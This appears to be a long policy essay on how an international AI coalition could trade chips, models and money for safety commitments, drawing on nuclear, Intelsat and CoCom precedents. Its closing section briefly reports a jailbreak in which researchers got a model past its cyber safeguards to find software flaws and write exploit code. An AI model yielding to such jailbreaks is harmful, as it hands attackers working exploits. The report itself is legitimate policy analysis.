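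An independent panel could at least publish its findings on every member, including the United States. Allies would have the best chance of getting Washington to accept a panel before they joined, while it still wanted their signatures. They could also ask Congress to end the government's bulk purchases of personal data before they join. If the coalition went ahead without that change, other members would have good reason to think its standards on repression were negotiable.

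## How an offer of technology persuades a state to join

Governments outside a coalition can refuse its rules, so the coalition has to make joining worthwhile. An offer of chips, models or money can do this only if the coalition can withhold it from outsiders. The offer must also be worth more to the state than the burden of the rules plus whatever it could get without joining, and the state must believe that the benefit will keep coming.

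Many of AI's benefits are hard to withhold. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes between resources that spread passively through the market and those shared deliberately. A coalition can use only the second kind as a reward, and the market already supplies much besides open-weight models. In January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, though not in some parts of Ukraine, according to the full GovAI study by Clare and colleagues.

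A coalition can also gain bargaining power by restricting trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market. The same study warns that leading states could do this, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. A country that accepted would be better off than if it refused, but possibly worse off than before the restrictions.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would get a benefit of 100 from membership, that following the rules would reduce that benefit by 30, and that staying out would give it 50. If the country trusted the coalition completely, it would join, because 70 is more than 50.

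Now suppose there is a chance *q* that the supplier will cut the country off even though it has kept the rules, perhaps because of a trade dispute. The country would lose the 100 and a further 40, because its hospitals and tax offices would have come to depend on the technology. On average, membership is then worth 70 − 140*q*, and the country joins only if

70 − 140*q* ≥ 50

The highest risk it will accept is therefore 20/140, or about 14 percent. If a rival supplier's offer raises the outside option by 20 percent, from 50 to 60, the limit halves to 10/140, or about 7 percent. If the outside option rises above 70, the country will stay out however much it trusts the coalition.

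For a benefit *B*, a cost of following the rules *C*, an outside option *O* and a further loss *L* after a cut-off, the general condition is *q* ≤ (*B* − *C* − *O*)/(*B* + *L*). Changing one part of the example at a time gives these limits:

| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of a cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The outside option rises from 50 to 60 | 7% |
| The rules cost 20 instead of 30 | 21% |
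| Membership is worth 120 instead of 100 | 25% |
| A backup system prevents the further loss of 40 | 20% |
| After a cut-off, the country can drop the rules and return to its outside option | 33% |

The last row is a reason not to demand exclusive membership, which American officials reportedly considered requiring in August. A country that keeps its other suppliers can take a bigger risk on the coalition.

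A government could not estimate most of this reliably, but it would have to consider the risk over the whole life of the arrangement. A 2 percent chance of a cut-off each year adds up to about 15 percent over eight years, which would be slightly too much for the country in the example.

### Holding members to the rules

A country might also join, take the benefits and ignore the rules. In the example, it would save 30 by cheating but lose 140 if the coalition caught and expelled it. Cheating therefore leaves it better off on average only if the chance of expulsion is below 30/140, or about 21 percent.

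The prospect of losing 140 discourages the country from joining as well as from cheating. Suppose it has a backup system and would lose only 100 if cut off. It will then accept more risk when it joins, but the coalition will have to catch and expel cheats at least 30 percent of the time to deter them.

The main difficulty with using technology as an inducement is that the supplier's ability to withdraw it lets the supplier enforce the rules but also makes the receiver dependent. If the technology can't be withdrawn, the receiver is safer but has less reason to keep its promises. Clare and colleagues describe how an arrangement that starts well could turn coercive if a country builds its public services around foreign models and the supplier later threatens to withdraw them unless the country adopts an unrelated policy.

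Ideally, a member wants a supplier that reliably cuts off countries that break the rules and never cuts off anyone else. A single government with other interests will find it hard to make that promise convincing. The promise might be more believable if a panel of several members had to approve each cut-off, though the supplying government would then have to accept limits on its own export policy.

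### What a coalition can share

The things a coalition could share differ in how useful they are, how easily the supplier can withdraw them and how much harm they could do. This rough comparison draws largely on the GovAI study:

| What the coalition shares | Value to the receiver | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Danger if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, if the country has electricity and engineers | It can stop future deliveries | High in large numbers, because the receiver could train its own models |
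| Cloud computing | High, without the need to build a data centre | Yes, quickly | Lower, because the provider can monitor large jobs |
| Access to models over the internet | High, if people have good connections | Yes, quickly | Moderate, because the supplier can filter requests |
| Model weights | High, if the country has chips to run them | No | High for the most capable models |
| Know-how | High, if the country also has chips and data | No | High for frontier training methods, low for basic skills |
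| Money | Useful everywhere | It can stop future payments | Low, unless the receiver spends it on dangerous systems |

A supplier of chips keeps some leverage after delivery. It cannot easily recover the chips, but Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A country that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep buying, but one that only needs chips for routine work such as tax administration can use old ones for much longer, which gives the supplier less leverage.

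The value of an item also depends on what the country already has. A country needs engineers to make much use of chips, and its people need internet access to benefit much from AI models. In 2023, only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet. Clare and colleagues recommend starting with cables, mobile networks and other basic infrastructure, which carries little risk and makes later offers more valuable. However, such infrastructure is a weak way to enforce rules because cables can't be taken back once they are buried.

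Money is the most flexible benefit, but a promise to pay for many years is hard to believe. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Companies' long-term promises can be hard to believe too. The "Windfall Clause", a proposal from 2019, would have AI developers commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI began with something similar, a cap on investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors.

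One way to make the promise firmer is to give a public fund shares in AI companies and let it pay out the dividends. The fund would already own the shares, so no parliament would have to approve the payments each year. The payments would also grow if AI companies took a much larger part of the world's income, which is when poorer countries would need them most.

Most existing offers are small. The American export credit agency approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

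### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, combines sharing and denial in one agreement, whose name echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept three commitments could join:

- Members regulate frontier AI at home according to common standards, which cover only catastrophic risks.
- The states that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with members in the global South.
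- Members work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, using cybersecurity, export controls and possibly controls built into chips.

Each commitment affects a different part of the participation condition. Sharing technology makes membership more valuable, narrow safety rules make it less burdensome, and export controls make staying out less attractive. The controls also stop non-members from undercutting members that accept safety rules.

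Receiving countries could choose from cheaper access to models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to take the lead in deciding what would attract them, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. That is sensible, because the American government is poorly placed to judge how much a country such as Ghana would value membership.

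A central organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Its experts would inspect members, and members would also review each other, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe does not specify who would vote on expulsion, but he expects allies to want procedures that restrain the more powerful members as the coalition comes to depend on their cooperation.

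He also recognizes that a member could leave and keep what it has received. He says benefits should be "robust to their defection", which rules out handing over large stocks of chips or the weights of dangerous models unless the coalition keeps some control over them. The coalition could stop providing most of the items on his list. That protects the coalition, but members would need considerable trust in it.

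China could weaken the plan by building its own chip industry. Withholding chips would then be much less effective, and other countries would have a better alternative to joining. O'Keefe concludes that the coalition might have to admit China in that case, and he leaves open whether members must be democracies.

### Certification and conditions on trade

A coalition could also make trade depend on safety rules without setting up a large aid programme. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", an international agency would check whether each country properly regulated frontier AI, and members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not. A country that later met the standard could buy them again.

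Only the countries in the chip supply chain would have to take part, and the agreement would leave most of the economy alone, since it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips. However, Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that excluded countries might consider it arrogant. In 2024 he thought smuggling was relatively small, but later American charges over diverted servers make that look optimistic.

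Ho and colleagues also suggest a condition on imports. An international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards, and members could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries. They compare this to aviation, where states bar flights from countries that the UN's aviation agency has not certified.

An import ban would put pressure on different countries than a chip ban would. Kenya imports most of its AI, so it would lose little if foreign markets refused Kenyan models, but it would suffer if it couldn't buy chips. China could lose many customers for its models even if it made all its own chips. The coalition would only have to let Chinese companies sell to its members, without giving China anything dangerous.

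The weakness is that members would have to turn away cheap products their own companies want, and would struggle to enforce the ban on open-weight models. The threat would work best against commercial services sold to banks, hospitals and governments, where the seller needs a contract and the buyer must show that it follows the law.

### Sharing knowledge so that a rival stops racing

An offer of technology might also persuade a rival to stop developing its most dangerous systems. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal mathematically. The race in its model lasts many rounds, unlike the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, so each side can punish the other for breaking the deal.

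Two countries, a leader and a "laggard", decide in each round whether to fund AI research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Each discovery brings a continuing benefit, which the countries split if both have the discovery. Any discovery could be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss.

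Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, sharing ends for good. The leader gives up half the benefit of each discovery it shares but is sure to reach transformative AI first. In return for giving up its chance of getting there first, the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

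A large gap between the leader and the laggard makes a deal easier if ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, because a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or give up without one. But if those benefits are large enough, the laggard will keep doing research even when it has almost no chance of winning, and the leader may share only if it fears being overtaken. The gap must then be neither too small nor too large for a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

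In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries. The calculation assumes that each round of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, that a discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative, and that losing is four times as bad as winning is good. When they made losing only as bad as winning is good, no gap allowed a deal, because the leader no longer feared the race enough to share.

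Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop racing in cases where cash can't. If the leader pays the laggard to do no research, the gap between them grows with every discovery, and the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects the payments to stop will start racing again before they do. The leader expects this and stops paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side has a reason to make the deal at all. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, and that threat keeps the leader to its promise. In some other cases, only cash works.

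Sharing technology complicates the choice between revocable and irrevocable benefits, because the leader cannot take back knowledge it has shared but can still withhold the next discovery. Access to a finished AI model would probably work more like cash, because the user learns little about how to build one. Stafford and Trager mention that option but do not model it.

The deal can sometimes work without perfect inspections. A laggard that could do research in secret may still choose not to if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe. A leader that could hide its discoveries can promise to share one at regular intervals. But after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether it is cheating.

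The model fits China, or a serious project by middle powers, much better than Kenya, which has no frontier programme to give up. A leader interested only in the race has little reason to offer Kenya anything. Such deals could also encourage other countries to start programmes so that they will be offered something in return for stopping.

The hardest term for China to accept would be letting the United States reach transformative AI first, since Salib thinks China would refuse any deal that left it permanently second. The model assumes that losing does a fixed amount of harm, but Beijing might fear that the winner could threaten its survival. The model also can't be used to determine whether the present gap is the right size, because nobody knows how many "discoveries" a lead of a few months represents.

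### Whether sharing spreads dangerous capabilities

Sharing technology could give more people the means to do harm. Clare and colleagues worry that a government could use advanced AI for intrusive surveillance, or that a terrorist group could use it to develop a biological weapon. Shared resources could also bring more developers into the AI race.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the effect of helping a laggard catch up depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, so closing the gap can increase the danger. Between bitter rivals, closing the gap can reduce it. This is a reason for caution about helping a moderately friendly country reach the frontier, even though it may look like the safest partner.

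Supporters of sharing can reply that many useful systems are not very dangerous. A coalition could provide tools for finding software flaws, detecting epidemics or improving harvests without giving anyone a frontier model's weights. Some of these tools would also protect the countries that supplied them, since cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders. But a tool that finds flaws for a bank to fix may also help an attacker, so the coalition would have to test even defensive systems before sharing them.

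For more capable models, a supplier can offer access only over the internet, block dangerous requests and limit how far users can modify the model. Cloud providers could look for signs that a customer is training a high-risk model. These methods are practical now, but they depend on the supplier monitoring its customers, and a foreign ministry or an army may not accept that.

Controls built into chips might reduce the need for such monitoring. Belfield describes chips that can be connected only in small groups, which would let a country run models but make it difficult to train a frontier one. He also describes chips that slow down or stop without regular signed permission, which the supplier could withhold if someone diverted them. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such controls would withstand a determined, well-funded government.

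Who controls permission to run the chips matters as much as whether the technology works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a domestic regulator and an international treaty body need substantially different things from hardware controls. A regulator can hold the key to chips in its own country. A treaty member would want to be sure that no single foreign government could switch off the chips its hospitals use, so several members might have to approve a shutdown. That would make politically motivated cut-offs less likely, but it would slow the response to a real emergency.

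Most of these safeguards make sharing safer by giving the supplier more control, which makes the receiver more dependent. A coalition could reduce this dependence by giving each member the weights of an older model that had passed safety tests, while keeping the newest model on its own servers. A member that lost access to the newest model could still use the older one for essential services, and would still have a reason to follow the rules to get the next model.

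## What nuclear, satellite and Cold War export agreements show

Governments have traded technology for cooperation before, including through nuclear power, communications satellites and Cold War export licences. These precedents help test the participation condition, under which a state joins only if the offer outweighs the burden of the rules, the risk of a cut-off and whatever it could get elsewhere. Each arrangement lasted for decades, long enough to see which states accepted the offer and whether they kept their commitments.

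### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, President Eisenhower presented "Atoms for Peace" to the UN General Assembly. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for power and research if they promised not to use that help for weapons. The Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and France soon offered help too, so a country that disliked one supplier's terms could often try another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that countries used it peacefully. Its checks, known as safeguards, combine inspections with records of nuclear material, but at first they covered only some of a country's facilities.

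The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires much more. A country without nuclear weapons promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share the technology. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but promise to negotiate disarmament.

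Almost every state joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that only North Korea left in the treaty's first 50 years and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

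The inspections worked less well than this suggests. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992, as Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). By then, the agency's analysts thought it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Iraq, another member, acquired enrichment technology largely in secret during the 1980s and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

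The treaty also promised more than some suppliers later wanted to provide. Enrichment, which makes uranium usable as fuel, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, are legal under safeguards, but both can produce material for a bomb. In 2004, President George W. Bush asked the main supplier countries to stop selling these technologies to states that did not have them, but they could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Obama administration instead tried to add restrictions to individual cooperation agreements. The United Arab Emirates accepted a ban on both technologies in 2009, but a supplier has little leverage when the buyer can cite an existing right. An AI coalition that attracted its first members with generous terms could have the same trouble adding conditions later.

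### India's test in 1974

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. But the agreement with Canada did not provide for international inspections, and India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had also not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty.

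Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export conditions. From 1978, the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their facilities, including those it had not supplied. The group adopted the same condition in 1992, according to Miller.

Cutting India off had a limited effect. CIRUS kept running until 2010. When the new American law stopped fuel deliveries to the Tarapur power station, France took over the supply in 1982 with Washington's consent. In July 2005, after three decades of restrictions, Bush agreed to resume nuclear trade with India, which by then had a nuclear arsenal and still had not joined the treaty. The deal gave India the treaty's main benefit, civilian nuclear trade, without requiring it to give up nuclear weapons, the treaty's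 main condition. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, attributes the deal to Washington's hope that India would counter China's rising power.

### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Political scientists disagree about whether India's case is typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between 1950 and 2000. He argues that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, makes a country more likely to seek and acquire a bomb, especially if it faces a security threat. Such help builds expertise and a nuclear bureaucracy, so a later government that wants a weapon can develop one more easily.

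In his dissertation, Fuhrmann followed each country until it began a weapons programme, if it ever did, and controlled for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political system. Each additional agreement was associated with an 11 or 12 percent higher chance of starting a programme in a given year, depending on which list of starting dates he used, and an 8 to 12 percent higher chance of acquiring a weapon. Argentina, for example, had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when it began its programme. Fuhrmann calculates that its risk rose by 88 percent over the decade, but he adds the eight increases together. His model implies that they compound, in which case the risk more than doubled.

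Other influences were much stronger. A military rivalry multiplied the chance of starting a programme almost tenfold, and an industrial economy about fourfold.

Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favoured allies and countries with which they shared an enemy. States already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive help, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* likewise found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided suppliers' choices. This complicates his main result, because a government that was quietly considering a bomb may have sought out agreements for that reason. It also means that suppliers often failed to use civilian help as an inducement, since they gave it to useful partners whether or not those partners accepted the rules.

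Miller notes that Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow link a higher risk of proliferation to the IAEA's own technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from preparing uranium to handling used fuel. Putting an international agency in charge of sharing therefore does not remove the danger. But the result concerns aid closely related to bomb-making, so it is not a strong reason to withhold, for example, help with medical uses of radiation.

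Miller is more optimistic. He found 28 countries that had a nuclear power programme, meaning a reactor in operation or under construction, at some point up to 2009 but never pursued weapons. Seven of them had inherited their reactors at independence. Another ten countries pursued weapons while they had a power programme, but only five of them had started the power programme first, and only Argentina had a working reactor when it began pursuing weapons.

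He then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000:

| Country's situation | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |

These percentages represent only about 15 new weapons programmes in total, so the last two rows are weak evidence for the usual fear. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for that, a reactor built or under construction raised the odds of a new weapons programme by about 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while an industrial economy raised them sevenfold.

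He suggests two reasons why nuclear power programmes do not lead to more weapons. Reactors attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. They also give a government more to lose from sanctions. At the time of his study, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

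Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. Such a country could have received plenty of training and advice without developing an industry that depended on imports. After a dispute, a supplier can withhold fuel for a power station but can't take back knowledge. If this explains why the findings differ, a coalition would do better to share AI services that need continuing supplies than the know-how to build frontier models. The evidence is thin, though, because few countries have sought nuclear weapons.

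Six of 13 statistical studies linked membership in the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The paper describes an analysis by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the most advanced attempt to measure the effect. They matched members with similar non-members and estimated that a country had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 percent chance inside it. Some of the gap may still reflect which countries chose to join, since a government with no interest in weapons loses nothing by joining and one that wants them has every reason to hide it. However, these hidden differences would have to be large to reverse the result.

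### Intelsat and shared ownership

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, offered its members part-ownership of a new technology. Like Airbus, it pooled the resources of several countries, but it included the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how a 1962 American law created a company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite network with other countries. The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but it wanted partners, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and partly because the telephone company AT&T might otherwise have built a system that served only rich countries. It also needed ground stations abroad.

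The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits, free access to the inventions and technical data, and contracts for their companies if the price and quality were competitive. They also accepted a single global system, which ruled out regional rivals.

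Votes depended on expected use, which members estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent, partly because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined. It could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 percent of the votes to get its way. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so it also needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States could win with the support of those three countries alone. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

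European governments considered threatening to build their own system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The new agreements, completed in 1971 and in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent. They also transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, created an assembly with one vote per country and allowed separate satellite systems under a set procedure.

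The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communication was domestic, so it had little use for an international network, and votes based on international calls would presumably have given it little influence. The United States also kept the negotiations away from the UN, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small.

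Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and had a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. The ban on rivals was harder to maintain. In the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. That condition protected Intelsat for a few years, but it also helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and became a lasting competitor to American launchers. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

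Forethought, a research organisation, proposes early Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it left the United States in control but gave allies real influence. Intelsat was also quick to set up. The first agreements came only two years after the American law, because a small group signed interim terms and postponed the hardest questions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from the project having a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

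Intelsat's voting rules would help only partly with that last aim. Allies could refuse to approve a budget, but a president who had seized power and controlled the data centres could ignore their votes. Sharing AI is also harder because the same frontier model has both military and commercial uses, whereas the American armed forces had their own satellites for classified messages, so their government could safely share the commercial ones. Forethought suggests giving full access to only a few founding members, possibly the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and more limited access to others.

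The interim bargain may also be less attractive to allies this time. Europe could accept a junior position in 1964 because it expected to be stronger when the talks reopened. If AI speeds up its own development, allies may expect the American lead to grow, and a promise to renegotiate later would be worth little to them. They would do best to bargain at the start, while American companies still need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

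### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, aimed to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. From 1950, its members met in Paris to agree on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods that they would not sell freely to the bloc. It eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty, inspectors or power to punish anyone. Any member could veto another's request for an exception, and each enforced the lists under its own law. O'Keefe thinks his "Chips for Peace" could at first look much like a modern CoCom.

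American aid encouraged members to comply. Western Europe was rebuilding with help from the Marshall Plan when CoCom began, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But the act let the president make exceptions, and presidents preferred that to cutting off an ally. The threat also mattered less as Europe recovered. In 1957, Britain abandoned the stricter controls that members had imposed on China during the Korean War, and most of the others followed.

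Licences gave the United States longer-lasting influence. A European company that used American parts or designs often needed American permission to re-export them, so it had a commercial reason to follow the rules. In the 1980s, the United States also offered easier licensing to non-members such as Switzerland and Finland if they adopted similar controls. A coalition could use access to AI chips in much the same way.

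Allies did not accept every restriction the United States wanted. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Allied governments, including Britain and France, told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration lifted the ban within months.

In the best-known violation of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad between 1982 and 1984. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could cut the complicated curves of quiet submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model.

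Governments learned of the deception only when a man who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom at the end of 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and took serious action only in 1987, after pressure from the United States. A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and, with some exceptions, barred Toshiba Machine's parent company from US government contracts.

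Restricting access to the American market was a stronger sanction than any CoCom had, and Japan quickly tightened its export law. However, the punishment came years after the machines had started work, and nobody could get them back. Some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, so analysts disagreed about how much harm they had done.

CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales.

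### Which features carry over to AI

Control of the technology is more concentrated in AI than in the nuclear industry. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. India could replace American fuel with French, but a country that lost access to ASML's machines would have no equivalent supplier. Concentration also makes each ally's enforcement more important, since one careless licensing office in the Netherlands could do more damage than several could in CoCom. The advantages of concentration apply to chips and the machines that make them, but in models China already offers a far more serious alternative than Intersputnik was.

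AI equipment also ages much faster than reactors or machine tools. The CIRUS reactor ran for half a century, and a good milling machine can last for decades, while the Carnegie model of data centres assumes that owners replace their chips every four years. A chip supplier therefore gets repeated chances to check a buyer's behaviour and attach conditions. Skills last much longer than chips. Training foreign engineers to build frontier models is the form of AI sharing most like early nuclear assistance, and it would be just as hard to undo.

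AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material in some respects. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a country has enriched it. AI inspectors could count chips, but the same chips can train a model for diagnosing cancer or for breaking into computers. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. An exported chip is more like the machines in Leningrad, because the supplier mostly has to trust the paperwork unless it can check the chip's location and use remotely. A cloud provider can check these much more easily, since the computing takes place in its own data centre.

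A supplier can cut off cloud access within minutes, which was impossible with a reactor or a milling machine. Past cases suggest, however, that its government may be unwilling to do this to enforce the rules. Presidents did not want to use the Battle Act against allies, and Bush resumed nuclear trade with India because he wanted its help against China. If the United Arab Emirates broke a coalition's rules on surveillance while hosting several gigawatts of American computing, the United States would have a similar reason to overlook the violation.

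## Whether allies can rely on American chips and models

Coalition members have more to fear from a supplier that cuts off partners who have kept the rules than from one that overlooks violations, though overlooking violations also weakens the coalition. A state will join only if it thinks the risk of being cut off is small enough. Partners can judge that risk from two recent US decisions. In May 2025 the United States dropped a system for allocating AI chips four months after announcing it, and in June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of the most capable AI models for 18 days.

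### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last days in office. The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies could sell any number of chips to 18 close allies and partners, including Britain and Japan. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. All other countries formed a middle group that faced limits.

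Ordinary buyers in a middle-group country could together import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards this cap, so it would not have affected most universities and hospitals. Trusted companies, which had to meet strict security standards, could exceed the cap. According to the White House, a trusted company from a middle-group country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. A trusted company from a close ally could place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

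Poland was in the middle group under these limits, so even one of the EU's smaller AI gigafactories, with 75,000 chips, would have exceeded Poland's national cap unless the operator had gained trusted status.

A government could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The White House also spoke of shared values in the use of AI, but being a democracy did not guarantee a country a place in the top group. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe among the partners left out. India and Israel were among those that complained.

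The rule also gave countries no way to move from the middle group to the top one. A government that signed an agreement would get another 50,000 chips and then have little reason to do more for the United States. The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments that they could move up, partly to counter the impression that Washington meant to exclude poorer countries permanently.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Middle-group countries benefited, since their caps disappeared. But the "global and enduring" status that the Biden White House had promised trusted companies never took effect. Biden had created the system without Congress, so the next president could abandon it without Congress too.

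The Carnegie Endowment had warned against replacing the rule with separate deals for each country. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker Microsoft's agreement with G42 and failed to reach a broader one with the UAE's government. Dozens of such negotiations could overwhelm the officials who issue licences and accidentally stop exports. The Trump administration has nevertheless relied largely on individual deals, such as its chip approvals for the Gulf, alongside the AI Exports Program. A partner that depends on such deals can get good terms, but it has no general rule to cite if its next order is delayed.

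### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Access was through Project Glasswing, which was due to include organisations in more than 15 countries.

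On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the danger.

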